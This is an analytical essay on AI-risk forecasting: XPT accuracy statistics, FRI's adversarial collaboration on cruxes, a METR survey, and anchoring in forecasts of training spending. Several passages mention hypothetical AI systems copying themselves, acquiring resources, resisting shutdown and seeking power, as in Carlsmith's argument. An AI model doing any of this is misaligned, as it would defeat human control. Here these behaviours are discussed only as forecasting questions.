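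The reliability of 0.3 is an assumption based on data from the Good Judgment Project, where the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next was 0.65. If each year's score came from about 100 questions, a standard formula for the reliability of shortened tests gives 0.41 for 38 questions and 0.27 for 20. XPT participants received a random selection of the short-run questions, so most of them probably answered fewer than 38 of those that have resolved. The next table shows how the result changes with the assumed reliability, keeping the reliability of the risk estimate at 0.8.

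| Assumed reliability of the accuracy score | How a true correlation of 0.3 would appear | Largest true correlation that fits an interval of ±0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

If the observed correlation is zero, the best estimate of the true correlation is also zero, however unreliable the measures are. Correcting for noise widens the range of possible correlations equally in both directions, so it provides no evidence for a link. Better forecasters might be somewhat less or somewhat more worried about extinction than the others.

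### Similar people and mixed questions

The participants were also unusually alike in skill. The superforecasters had been strictly selected for accuracy, and the experts who stayed had volunteered for months of forecasting. A narrow range of skill weakens correlations, just as height predicts success at basketball less well among professionals than among schoolchildren.

Suppose the correlation between skill and risk estimates is 0.4 in a wider population, and skill varies half as much among XPT participants. The correlation in the tournament would then be about 0.21, and the reliabilities assumed above would reduce the measured correlation to 0.10. This weak correlation is the relevant one for deciding how far to trust the tournament's experts against its superforecasters, because both groups fall within the narrow range of skill. Testing whether forecasting skill affects views of extinction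 at all would require a much more varied sample.

FRI's overall score also combined questions where optimism about technology improved accuracy, such as the AI benchmarks, with questions where it reduced accuracy, such as those on hydrogen and carbon capture. If worry about AI had a correlation of 0.3 with accuracy on each of the four AI questions in the earlier section, a correlation of only −0.035 on each of the other 34 would cancel it in the overall average, assuming that scores vary equally on every question. This kind of cancellation is plausible because the experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to both rapid AI progress and extinction from AI. A separate score for the AI questions would be a fairer test, but with so few questions it would be very noisy.

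The biggest difficulty is that the people who disagreed most about extinction made similar short-run forecasts. FRI found surprisingly high agreement on the 45 shorter-run questions between the participants most and least concerned about AI. If one forecaster puts extinction from AI at 10% and another puts it at 0.01%, but they agree about next year's benchmark scores and the price of hydrogen, they will receive the same accuracy score whatever happens. We would then expect a correlation near zero between short-run accuracy and extinction estimates, even if one of them is a far better judge of distant risks.

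Forecasting skill may therefore still transfer to long-run questions for some people, but the result shows that these 38 questions can't identify them.

### Predicting other forecasters

Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback is slow and short-run proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. One remedy is to score people on how well they predict other forecasters' answers (their intersubjective accuracy), as the XPT did with reciprocal scoring.

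By this measure, accuracy was related to views of risk. Within both groups, the people who predicted others best tended to give lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction. Hadshar gives separate medians for the best-scoring fifth of each group:

| AI risk by 2100 | All superforecasters | Best 16 superforecasters | All AI experts | Best 5 AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |
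| Extinction | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |

The best-scoring experts gave a lower estimate for extinction than the superforecasters as a whole. If skill at predicting other people indicates skill at predicting the world, this supports the lower estimates. The earlier experiment with reciprocal scoring offers some evidence for that link, at least for short-run events.

But someone can predict colleagues' forecasts well and still be wrong about the world. If all forecasters share a mistaken assumption, the person who understands their thinking best will reproduce the mistake and earn a high score. Hadshar also points out that superforecasters scored better than experts overall because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have discussed forecasts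 with one another for years, so they may just have known their friends' opinions.

Familiarity cannot easily explain the pattern within each group, but projection, the tendency to assume that others think as you do, might. Most participants gave low estimates of extinction risk, so anyone who gave a high estimate and assumed that others agreed would have predicted their answers badly. If the typical estimate had been 30%, people with low estimates would have been the ones at a disadvantage. But projection alone should favour people near the middle, and the best superforecasters' median estimate of extinction risk was only about a quarter of their group's. That comparison involves 16 people, and the one for experts involves five.

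The results for the two kinds of accuracy are compatible. Suppose intersubjective accuracy has a correlation of 0.3 with short-run accuracy and −0.3 with estimates of extinction risk, and nothing else connects short-run accuracy to those estimates. The correlation between short-run accuracy and the risk estimates would then be −0.09, which is well inside the interval of ±0.15, so FRI could easily have failed to detect it.

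### Extreme views about the distant future

Karger and colleagues found another pattern that counts against the higher estimates. Participants most convinced of the danger from AI made particularly extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run. They also overestimated other people's long-run forecasts of AI risk.

Karger and colleagues think this pattern fits people who look for evidence that confirms their views, and who do so more freely as the risk of embarrassment falls. A forecaster who expects disaster can predict it for 2100 without ever being scored, but an extreme forecast for 2024 would soon look foolish. On this account, the moderate short-run forecasts show what these participants believe when they expect to be checked, and their long-run forecasts deserve less weight.

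A more innocent explanation for the difference between short and long horizons is that most arguments for extinction from AI concern systems far more capable than those of 2022. Someone who accepts these arguments has no particular reason to make unusual forecasts about hydrogen prices or exam scores two years ahead, just as a geologist can expect a major earthquake within 80 years without forecasting one for next year. To decide between the explanations, researchers would have to find near-term events that would be expected if the arguments were right, and see whether worried forecasters are willing to bet on them.

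The lack of feedback also makes sceptics' forecasts hard to check. If a superforecaster puts the chance of extinction by 2030 at one in a million, events will almost certainly never show whether one in a thousand would have been more accurate. Strongly worried participants overestimated other people's forecasts, which is better evidence of bias because FRI could check those estimates. The error is a reason to doubt how well they had listened to their colleagues, but only a weak reason to doubt their view of AI.

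### Percentages and odds

All these comparisons depend on a stated probability, such as 0.38% or 3%, being a fairly stable measure of what someone thinks. A survey of the public casts doubt on this. When FRI asked for the risk of extinction in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, estimates were about six orders of magnitude lower than when it asked for percentages, which is roughly the difference between 3% and 1 in 33 million.

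People may think of percentages as a scale from 1 to 99 and express "very unlikely" as 1% or 2%. Odds may remind them of lotteries and lightning, whose probabilities are far smaller. But the format may not be the only cause. One reader suggested that the examples of very unlikely events given with the odds question could have lowered the answers. The reader proposed repeating the survey with very rare events, such as death by lightning, as examples for the percentage question, and nothing rarer than 1 in 100 for the odds question.

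An FRI employee, replying online in a personal capacity, thought the effect was probably smaller among tournament participants, because the experts had mostly formed their views beforehand and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. That seems right, but even a much smaller effect could matter. The experts' median for extinction from AI was eight times the superforecasters', a gap of 0.9 orders of magnitude. If the percentage format raised the experts' answers by only 15% as much as it raised the public's, on a logarithmic scale, and did not change the superforecasters' answers, it would account for the entire gap.

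There is no evidence that this happened. The experts also gave higher estimates than the superforecasters for catastrophe, where the probabilities are larger and easier to handle, which suggests that much of the disagreement is real. Karger has said that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of low-probability events, so the ranking of the groups is probably more reliable than their specific estimates.

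### Forecasts that ran for 25 years

Direct evidence about long-range forecasting is scarce, partly because old predictions are hard to score. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* cites a 1980 forecast that the world's population would grow by 55% from 1975 to reach 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion. The forecast was within 5% of that, but it gave no range or probability, so we can't tell whether the forecaster would have considered it a success.

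Tetlock collected some forecasts that avoid this problem. In 1988 and 1997 he asked people how likely it was that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, and prove it with a verifiable test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. Some also gave probabilities for changes to national borders. These are slow-moving topics, and he and his co-authors kept only those in which between 5% and 25% of cases changed over 25 years. If fewer than 5% changed, almost anyone would look accurate by forecasting no change.

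Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, studied forecasts the last of which came due in 2022. Specialists predicted the spread of nuclear weapons better than generalists did, but had no advantage on border changes. Accuracy also fell faster over longer periods for border changes, where expertise had given no advantage at short range.

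That last result comes closest to showing that short-run accuracy is related to long-run accuracy. It suggests assessing accuracy separately for each topic, because a group that forecasts AI well over two years might also lose accuracy more slowly over 25 years, even if its overall score is average. But the comparison covered only two topics, and its generalists were not superforecasters, since nobody identified any until more than a decade later.

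Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the samples were small, the probability scale was flawed and the forecasters had little time to think. They counted anyone as an expert who had postgraduate training in a relevant discipline and saw the topic as central to their profession. Even after a quarter of a century, the comparison between the two groups can depend on one or two events. When the researchers rescored the forecasts as if history had gone differently, they found that the experts' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022 and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

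The study also examined how people add up risk over time. If the chance of a nuclear war is 1% each year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one in a century is:

1 − (1 − 0.01)^100 ≈ 63.4%

Many people form an impression of how dangerous something is and give nearly the same number for any period. XPT participants faced this problem when they estimated the probability of extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100. The superforecasters' medians imply an average extinction risk from AI of about 0.0015% a year between 2030 and 2050, rising to 0.007% a year between 2050 and 2100. The experts' medians imply a fall from 0.054% to 0.038% a year over the same periods.

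The experts' implied annual risk falls after 2050. Some of them may believe that the danger is greatest when very capable AI first appears and that humanity will be safer if it survives that period. Others may have chosen a figure for 2050 and raised it too little for 2100. The medians don't show which explanation is right, and the annual rates are only rough because each median comes from a different question. The experts' rate is about 36 times the superforecasters' before 2050 and about five times afterwards, so the groups differ most about the years for which evidence will arrive soonest.

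### The questions due in 2030

The next large set of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One of them, question 51, is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on the dangers of advanced AI, will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

If Bostrom affirms it, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 0.99 to 0.91, or about 1.09 to 1. Only a "yes" would change anyone's opinion much. The answer also depends on one person's judgement of what counts as general intelligence, so a forecaster could predict the technology correctly but be wrong about how Bostrom would judge it.

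Other questions cover the date of the first publicly known advanced AI, US spending on computer research, the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work, and the share of US output that comes from software and information services. These would show whether AI is changing the economy as well as benchmark scores. Participants also forecast global temperature, the use of nuclear weapons and the number of international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths. Both groups expected about two such emergencies, so the result will be of little use in judging which group forecasts better.

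FRI intends to compare accuracy over five to eight years with accuracy over two, and to check again whether accuracy is linked to estimates of extinction risk. More questions will make the accuracy scores more reliable, but only gradually. Doubling the number of scored questions would raise a reliability of 0.3 to 0.46. The number of participants stays the same, so another correlation of zero would reduce the largest true correlation compatible with the data only from 0.31 to about 0.25. Questions on which worried and unworried forecasters gave clearly different answers would help more than a larger number of questions on which they agreed.

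## A structured debate between people who disagreed about AI risk

Critics blamed the XPT's failure to produce agreement about extinction from AI on shallow debate and the choice of experts. FRI tested these explanations in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. The two sides hardly changed their views, and little of their disagreement was about events before 2030.

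### Participants and procedure

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), describe two groups of 11 people. The sceptics had all put extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the XPT and had explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI, all of whom FRI expected to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of them. Several had strong public records on short-run forecasts.

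FRI picked these people because they disagreed, so we can't use the gap between them to estimate how far a typical superforecaster differs from a typical AI expert. The study also had no group of superforecasters who were worried about AI, which makes it hard to separate the effect of forecasting skill from the effect of prior opinion.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. "Existential catastrophe" meant either human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, fewer than a million people remain or the world economy produces less than $1 trillion a year.

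Participants worked on the project for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant spent 31, partly because FRI gave the sceptics extra reading on AI risk and question sessions with specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two tried to summarise each other's views. Participants and staff suggested about 250 possible cruxes. FRI turned the best into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts, then chose four for forecasts of about an hour.

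### How far views moved

The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six members of the concerned group lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said this was because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4, so the debate itself explains little of the fall. By the end, the highest estimate among the sceptics was 2% and the lowest in the concerned group was 2.4%, so the groups still did not overlap.

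The two groups don't seem to have disagreed because they misunderstood each other. FRI asked participants for the three best arguments on each side, and they described their opponents' case much as the opponents did. Both groups reported, for example, that sceptics thought it would be very hard to kill everyone, and that concerned participants thought nobody knew how to make advanced AI pursue the goals its developers intend.

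Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence that the groups understood each other, which seems about right. They compared the lists themselves and did not ask participants whether the other side had understood them, though a few complained that it hadn't.

### How to measure a crux

A good crux has to be capable of changing someone's mind, and the result that would change it can't be too unlikely. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary forecaster, Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, she will raise her estimate to 28%. Her estimate if it doesn't follows from the other numbers, because her two possible future estimates, weighted by their chances, must average to her present one:

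(20% − 0.35 × 28%) / 0.65 ≈ 15.7%

Alice therefore expects a 35% chance of moving up by 8 points and a 65% chance of moving down by 4.3 points. Her average movement, ignoring direction, is 5.6 points.

FRI's main measure, the value of information, works on a logarithmic scale instead, because a change from 0.1% to 0.2% can matter more than one from 15% to 18%. It measures how much of a person's uncertainty the answer should remove. The uncertainty in a probability p is:

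Uncertainty = −p ln(p) − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

This is zero when p is 0 or 1 and largest when p is 50%. Alice's uncertainty is 0.500 now, and its expected value after she learns the answer to the question is 0.490, so the answer would remove about 2% of her uncertainty on average. Learning whether AI causes a catastrophe would remove all of it. A reduction of about 2% was typical of the best questions for the concerned group.

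A second measure, the value of discrimination, estimates how much learning the answer to a question would narrow the gap between two people. In a perfect crux, they would agree about what an event would mean but disagree about whether it will happen. Suppose both think catastrophe is very likely if AI transforms the economy by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise, but only one expects the transformation. They disagree about the risk now but will mostly agree in 2030.

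### The strongest cruxes

The table gives median forecasts for some of the highest-ranked questions due by 2030. METR's question appears twice because it mattered to both sides. FRI calculated each median separately, so the figures in a row are not always exactly consistent with each other.

| Group and question | Chance of "yes" | Risk if "yes" | Risk if "no" | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
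| Sceptics: the median XPT superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 0.02% | 1.15% |
| Sceptics: METR or a similar body finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1% | 0.10% | 0.90% |
| Sceptics: top superforecasters are over 90% sure that a technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% | 0.45% |
| Concerned: three of five named AI safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 32.4% | 2.43% |
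| Concerned: major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 18.9% | 2.04% |
| Concerned: experts agree on a theoretical solution to making AI safe | 5% | 2% | 23.8% | 1.51% |
| Concerned: METR's question, as above | 25% | 25% | 22.8% | 1.35% |

Each group's best question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. FRI thinks participants mostly treated such a change as a sign of important new evidence, rather than planning to copy their peers. But these questions don't specify what that evidence would be. The sceptics' best question also assumes that superforecasters are good judges of AI risk, which is the point in dispute. If the safety researchers halved their estimates, the median sceptic would not change theirs.

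Ezra Karger suggested to Rodriguez and Harris that war matters to the concerned group because it could start a race to build powerful AI. He compared the race to a Manhattan Project, which might also increase the danger from biological weapons.

Six questions had no value for the median person in either group. They included whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year and whether the US government would require tests of AI systems before release. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, the data and code behind the project, includes a similar example from a sceptic with the alias Eve. She saw a 15% chance that AI would play a large part in major cyberattacks by 2030 and that a breach would kill or injure at least 100 people. Her estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 3% whether or not this happened.

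Some questions may have scored zero because of their wording. Both groups cared whether AI systems with different goals would all tend to seek resources and resist shutdown. But a question about four peer-reviewed demonstrations of this scored zero for the median participant, perhaps because people thought it too easy to satisfy. METR's question, which covered similar behaviour in more demanding conditions, was among the highest scoring.

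### How much of the gap a crux would close

METR's question would reduce disagreement more than any other for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. FRI illustrates the effect with Blake, a sceptic who put the risk at 0.20%, and Yael, a concerned participant who put it at 22.9%. Their forecasts were:

| | Chance of "yes" | Risk if "yes" | Risk if "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
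| Blake | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap in risk estimates | | 30.3 points | 19.2 points |

Blake and Yael are 22.7 points apart now. A "yes" would push them further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly would. A "no" would bring them closer. FRI combined their two forecasts of the result into a single probability of about 22%, which gives an expected gap of:

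0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points

The question should therefore close about one point of the gap. FRI's logarithmic measure puts the reduction at 5.35%, or 1.2 points.

The gap is expected to narrow only because Blake and Yael disagree about what METR will find. If both gave a "yes" a 31.5% chance, the larger gap after a "yes" would cancel the smaller gap after a "no", and the expected gap would stay at about 22.7 points. The same is true of any two people who agree on the chance of a "yes", as long as the same person stays more worried whatever the answer. A question can be expected to close much of the gap only if the two people disagree strongly about what will happen by 2030 and the answer would greatly change at least one person's estimate. As the Forecasting Research Institute points out, if one question could be expected to settle a big disagreement, the two people would probably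 disagree less already.

The same calculation can also show a gap widening. Riley, who was concerned, put the risk at 30% and would lower it to 15% if the named safety researchers halved their estimates. Riley gave the halving a 20% chance. Claire, a sceptic who put the risk at 0.0000001%, gave the halving a 1% chance and would keep the same risk estimate either way. Because Claire thinks the halving so unlikely, their expected gap grows from 30 percentage points to about 33.

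These figures apply to one question at a time. FRI did not ask what people would believe after several surprises, so several cruxes together might close more of the gap than the best single one. People may also be poor judges of what will persuade them. The concerned group's median fell by five points in two months, several times the change expected from the best crux by 2030. The reason people gave most often was a political reaction to AI that had surprised them.

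Most of the questions resolve in 2030. METR or a similar body could announce a "yes" sooner, but a "no" can't come before the deadline, and the expected narrowing of disagreement on METR's question comes from a "no". Researchers will therefore have to wait until the end of 2030 to learn whether concerned participants who see no sign of these abilities lower their estimates as they said they would.

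### What the disagreement was about

Both sides expected powerful AI this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median answer to FRI was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

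Puzzlingly, the sceptics expected such capable AI by 2100 but thought it would need another 350 years to become dominant. Some said that AI would need physical abilities as well as mental ones, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people. These reasons might explain a delay, but hardly one of centuries, and FRI lists the gap as a subject for further research. The question was also ambiguous. A reader of FRI's summary asked whether the question covered people who follow the advice of loyal AI systems, or who gradually become partly artificial.

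The groups started from different parts of the historical record. Sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, which makes the extinction of a species as numerous and widespread as humans look very unlikely within 80 years. Concerned participants started from the species that died out when humans arrived, such as large mammals on most continents. The next section discusses how to choose between these starting points.

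Participants also disagreed about how far to trust an argument with many steps. Several sceptics said that extinction would require a long series of events, each uncertain. One concerned participant replied that survival also requires many things to go right.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith had made the steps explicit in a 2021 report on AI systems that seek power. He gave a 65% chance that people would be able to build the relevant kind of system by 2070, and 80% that they would have strong incentives to. He put the chance that safe versions would be much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones at 40%. The other steps were that some systems would seek power in very harmful ways (65%), that humanity would permanently lose control as a result (40%), and that this would be an existential catastrophe (95%). Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so they multiply:

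0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%

Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Superforecasters from Good Judgment reviewed the argument in 2023 and gave a lower probability than he did. Two people can disagree greatly about the total risk without disagreeing greatly about any step in the argument, so there may be no single crux. For example, someone who gives each step three-quarters of Carlsmith's original probability ends up at about 0.9%.

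The two groups also disagreed about how society would respond. Sceptics expected developers and governments to notice early signs of danger and respond with testing, security and restrictions. Concerned participants thought commercial and political competition would push companies ahead before they knew how to control their systems. This helps explain why the sceptics wanted to see demonstrations of danger. If AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, they would raise their median estimate from 0.1% to 1.3%, because this would show both that AI was dangerous and that precautions had failed. They put the chance of this happening at about 0.25%.

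### Agreement over a longer period

The two groups' forecasts were much closer when FRI asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of harms. These included extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the human population and a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that at least one would happen, and the median concerned participant gave 40%.

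Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the disagreement was largely about when AI will become dangerous. The thousand-year question supports this, but it changed the outcome as well as the period, and either change could have narrowed the gap between the groups. In another question, FRI changed only the outcome, to AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the medians were 1% and 32%. The gap was still very large, so timing probably does explain much of the disagreement, although this question left out the harms to well-being.

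Many of the sceptics also found their own estimates worryingly high. One wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should prompt the same policy response as a 25% chance. People whose risk estimates differ by a factor of more than a hundred may therefore still agree on some precautions.

### The 2025 pilot on faster AI research

In August 2025 METR published a survey, run with FRI, of ten superforecasters and eight experts on what would happen if AI systems took over much of the work of improving AI. The experts had experience in AI forecasting or technical AI research, but only one had a doctorate in computer science, and METR warns that they do not represent AI specialists in general.

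The survey measured progress by "effective compute", which combines extra computing power with better methods. If developers use twice as much computing power, and new methods need only half as much for the same result, effective compute rises fourfold. METR asked whether effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018, which would be three times the earlier pace.

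| Chance of a threefold acceleration | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| With no condition | 8% | 20% |
| If AI outperforms researchers on month-long, open-ended projects | 18% | 20.5% |

The condition reduced the gap from 12 points to 2.5, almost entirely because superforecasters raised their forecasts. METR concludes that seeing how AI does on such projects would resolve most of this disagreement. That holds if AI succeeds, but the expected effect also depends on how likely success is and on what people would think after a failure, as with the cruxes above.

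A high score on RE-Bench, which has research tasks that take about a day, would have given forecasters little new information because many of them already expected one by 2027. At the end of 2025, the best score was still below the survey's threshold of 1.4. The experts in the survey thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

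The groups were much further apart on what faster progress would do to the world. METR asked about four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving in one year and disasters on the scale of Covid-19. For every event, the superforecasters' median forecast was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%. Both groups raised their forecasts by similar proportions when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, so the gap remained.

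Their written explanations suggest why. Experts mostly took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived, and they expected it to transform energy use. Superforecasters were divided on whether it had arrived, and they thought physical limits and human intervention would prevent the extreme outcomes. As in the 2023 debate, evidence about what AI can do narrowed disagreement about further technical progress but did not settle what that progress would lead to.

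There were 18 participants, and some disagreed by several orders of magnitude, so one or two people could shift these medians a lot. METR calls the results suggestive and wants to understand the disagreement better before running a larger survey. Forecasters could learn before 2029 that a threefold acceleration has happened, but they can't rule one out until then.

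## Status-quo anchoring and the choice of reference class

In the debates about AI risk, sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly. This works well for most geopolitical questions. If a president has a 1% chance of leaving office in any month, the chance of leaving within six months is about 6%, so a forecaster who starts from "still in office" and moves a few points with the news will rarely be far wrong. The same habit may explain why superforecasters underestimated AI progress, because many quantities in AI grow by a roughly constant percentage, so their levels keep changing.

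### Anchoring and exponential growth

Status-quo anchoring means starting from the present value and adjusting too little. Exponential growth bias means treating a quantity that grows by a constant percentage as if it grew by a constant amount. Suppose spending on a technology rises from $10 million to $20 million in a year. If it keeps doubling every year, it will reach $160 million three years later. Someone who adds $10 million a year will expect $50 million, and someone who anchors on the present might expect $25 million.

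Status-quo anchoring and exponential growth bias both make forecasts too low for anything that grows fast. Anchoring should also make forecasts too low when a quantity rises by a steady amount, and too high when it falls. Exponential growth bias should matter only where growth compounds, and the error should get worse the further ahead people look.

Superforecasters do not anchor on the status quo for every technology. In the XPT, their forecast for the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would capture in 2024 was 32 times the actual amount, when a forecast of no change would have been nearly right. Good Judgment reports that in LEAP, superforecasters expected AI to beat them on ForecastBench sooner than experts or the public did. If anchoring explains their errors on AI, they must anchor on some questions and not on others.

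In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026), who writes about AI and joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, describes a form of exponential growth bias in his own forecasts. He had not fully appreciated that on a steady exponential trend, a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. He had been treating the first more like a rise from 10% to 12%. Treating each doubling as an equal step works only while scores are low, since a score of 60% can't double, and forecasters who kept doing so as scores rose would overshoot. The respondents to AI Digest's survey who expected 88% on SWE-bench Verified may have made a similar mistake.

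### Extrapolating the time horizon

The LEAP question about METR's 80% time horizon makes it possible to compare a panel's forecast with several mechanical ones. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon was about 1.5 hours, and the end of the year was 8.4 months away. If the horizon doubles every d months, then:

Horizon at the end of 2026 = 1.5 hours × 2^(8.4/d)

| Assumption | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
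|---|---|
| No change | 1.5 hours |
| The same rise in hours as over the previous 8.4 months | 2.6 hours |
| Doubling every seven months | 3.4 hours |
| Doubling every four months | 6.4 hours |

The second row assumes that the horizon had been doubling every four months and that a forecaster then extended it in a straight line, as someone with exponential growth bias would.

The panel's medians were 3.5 hours for superforecasters, 3.4 for experts and 3 for the public. The superforecaster and expert medians were well above no change and above the straight line. They almost exactly match a doubling time of seven months, which is about the pace over METR's whole record since 2019. The pace since 2024 is closer to four months. So these medians look more like forecasts based on an older, slower trend than like anchoring on the present value. But a group's median can match a trend by accident,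 and some panelists may have expected the faster trend and then allowed for a slowdown or measurement problems.

Todd gives the same explanation for his own early errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or fall back to the earlier rate, and he often forecast something halfway between. On the horizon question, halfway would have been just under 5 hours. By the time he answered it, he had moved further towards the faster trend and predicted 6 hours, with a range of about 5 to 9.

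The starting value matters about as much as the trend over so short a period. On 8 May METR published a horizon of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. From there, a seven-month doubling time gives 6.7 hours at the end of the year, and a four-month doubling time gives 12. The slow trend from the new value gives a higher forecast than the fast trend from the old one. Progress on this measure comes in jumps, so a forecaster with the wrong doubling time can still be right by luck if no strong model appears in the last few months of the year.

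Over longer periods, the doubling time matters most. If a forecaster assumes a doubling time of seven months and the true figure is four, the forecast will be too low by a factor of 2.4 after one year and almost 15 after three. An error that looks small on a year-end question can therefore move a forecast of general AI by decades.

### Spending on the largest training runs

The clearest sign of anchoring in the XPT is in the forecasts of the largest AI experiment's cost. The superforecasters' answers implied that this cost would grow by 6.4% to 11% a year, compared with Epoch AI's range of 34% to 91%. According to one team's account, quoted by Hadshar, its lower estimates, including the median, "anchor on present project costs with a modest multiplier". Its higher estimates followed Ajeya Cotra in expecting fast growth until spending reached limits set by company budgets or by the share of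 national income that countries have devoted to their largest projects.

The two growth rates aren't strictly comparable. Hadshar inferred the superforecasters' rate from their forecasts for 2024 and 2050, a period in which rapid growth would have to slow. Over those 26 years, growth of 91% a year would turn $60 million into more than $1,000 trillion, roughly ten times the world economy. Even growth of 34% a year would turn it into about $120 billion. If a forecaster expected spending to grow by 60% a year until 2030 and very little afterwards, their average rate for the whole period would look cautious.

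But the superforecasters' forecasts were also low in the near term. At the growth rates they forecast, an experiment that cost $35 million in 2024 would cost between about $175 million and $530 million in 2050. Spending may have reached that range by 2025. By Epoch AI's estimate, training xAI's Grok 4, released that July, took about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations. That many calculations would cost about $130 million at the price Cotra expected large companies to pay in 2025, or about $700 million at the retail price the superforecasters expected in 2024. Both prices are old forecasts, so these costs are rough, but even $130 million would mean that spending grew by nearly 50% a year from Epoch AI's figure of $60 million for 2023.

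By the same rough estimate, Cotra's assumption of $1 billion for 2025 was too high by a factor of 1.4 to 8, while the superforecasters' median, carried forward a year, was too low by a factor of 3 to 18. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a review of Cotra's model of AI timelines, judges that she and Tom Davidson, who built a related model, came pretty close on how much companies would be willing to spend and more or less predicted the boom in data centres.

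The superforecasters had a better reason for their low forecasts than inertia. One team noted that an earlier trend would have put the cost of the largest experiment of 2021 at between $0.2 billion and $1.5 billion, whereas GPT-3, the OpenAI model it used for comparison, had cost only $4.6 million. Even the low end of that range was at least 40 times GPT-3's cost. Other teams pointed out that costs had stayed near $10 million for several years. Another wondered whether researchers had recently been spending to show off, and whether companies would soon spend more sensibly. Forecasters had seen the steep trend break, so they replaced it with a flat one, just before spending rose sharply again.

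Hadshar put the XPT's forecasts into Epoch AI's model for estimating when transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to transform the economy, will arrive. The median date was 2036 with Epoch AI's own inputs, 2065 with the superforecasters' and 2052 with the experts'. The growth of spending accounted for more of the difference than any other input, closely followed by the rate at which algorithms improve.

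Low inputs explain only part of the superforecasters' scepticism, however. The model gave a 76% chance of transformative AI by 2070 with Epoch AI's inputs and 53% with the superforecasters', a difference of 23 percentage points. FRI also asked participants directly for the probability, defining transformative AI as a scenario in which the world economy in some year is more than 15% larger than in any earlier year. The superforecasters' median answer was 3.75%, almost 50 points below the model's result with their inputs. The gap was similar for the experts, whose inputs gave 65% and whose direct answer was 16%.

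Someone can reasonably reject the model, because it extrapolates past trends and Epoch AI does not present its output as the considered view of its staff. FRI's question was also about economic growth, whereas the model works from the computing power such AI would need. The world economy has never grown by 15% in a year, so a forecaster who starts from its history will give a low number whatever happens to training costs. The gap may therefore come partly from the different questions and partly from which history forecasters started from.

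### How the reference class decides the answer

The forecasts of training costs show how much the choice of period can matter. Extrapolating the steep trend up to 2018 would have given $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than 3,000 times Epoch AI's figure of $60 million for 2023. Extrapolating the flat trend from 2018 to 2022 would have given about $10 million, a sixth of Epoch AI's figure. The flat trend was the cautious choice and much more accurate for 2023, but it soon became a poor guide to later costs.

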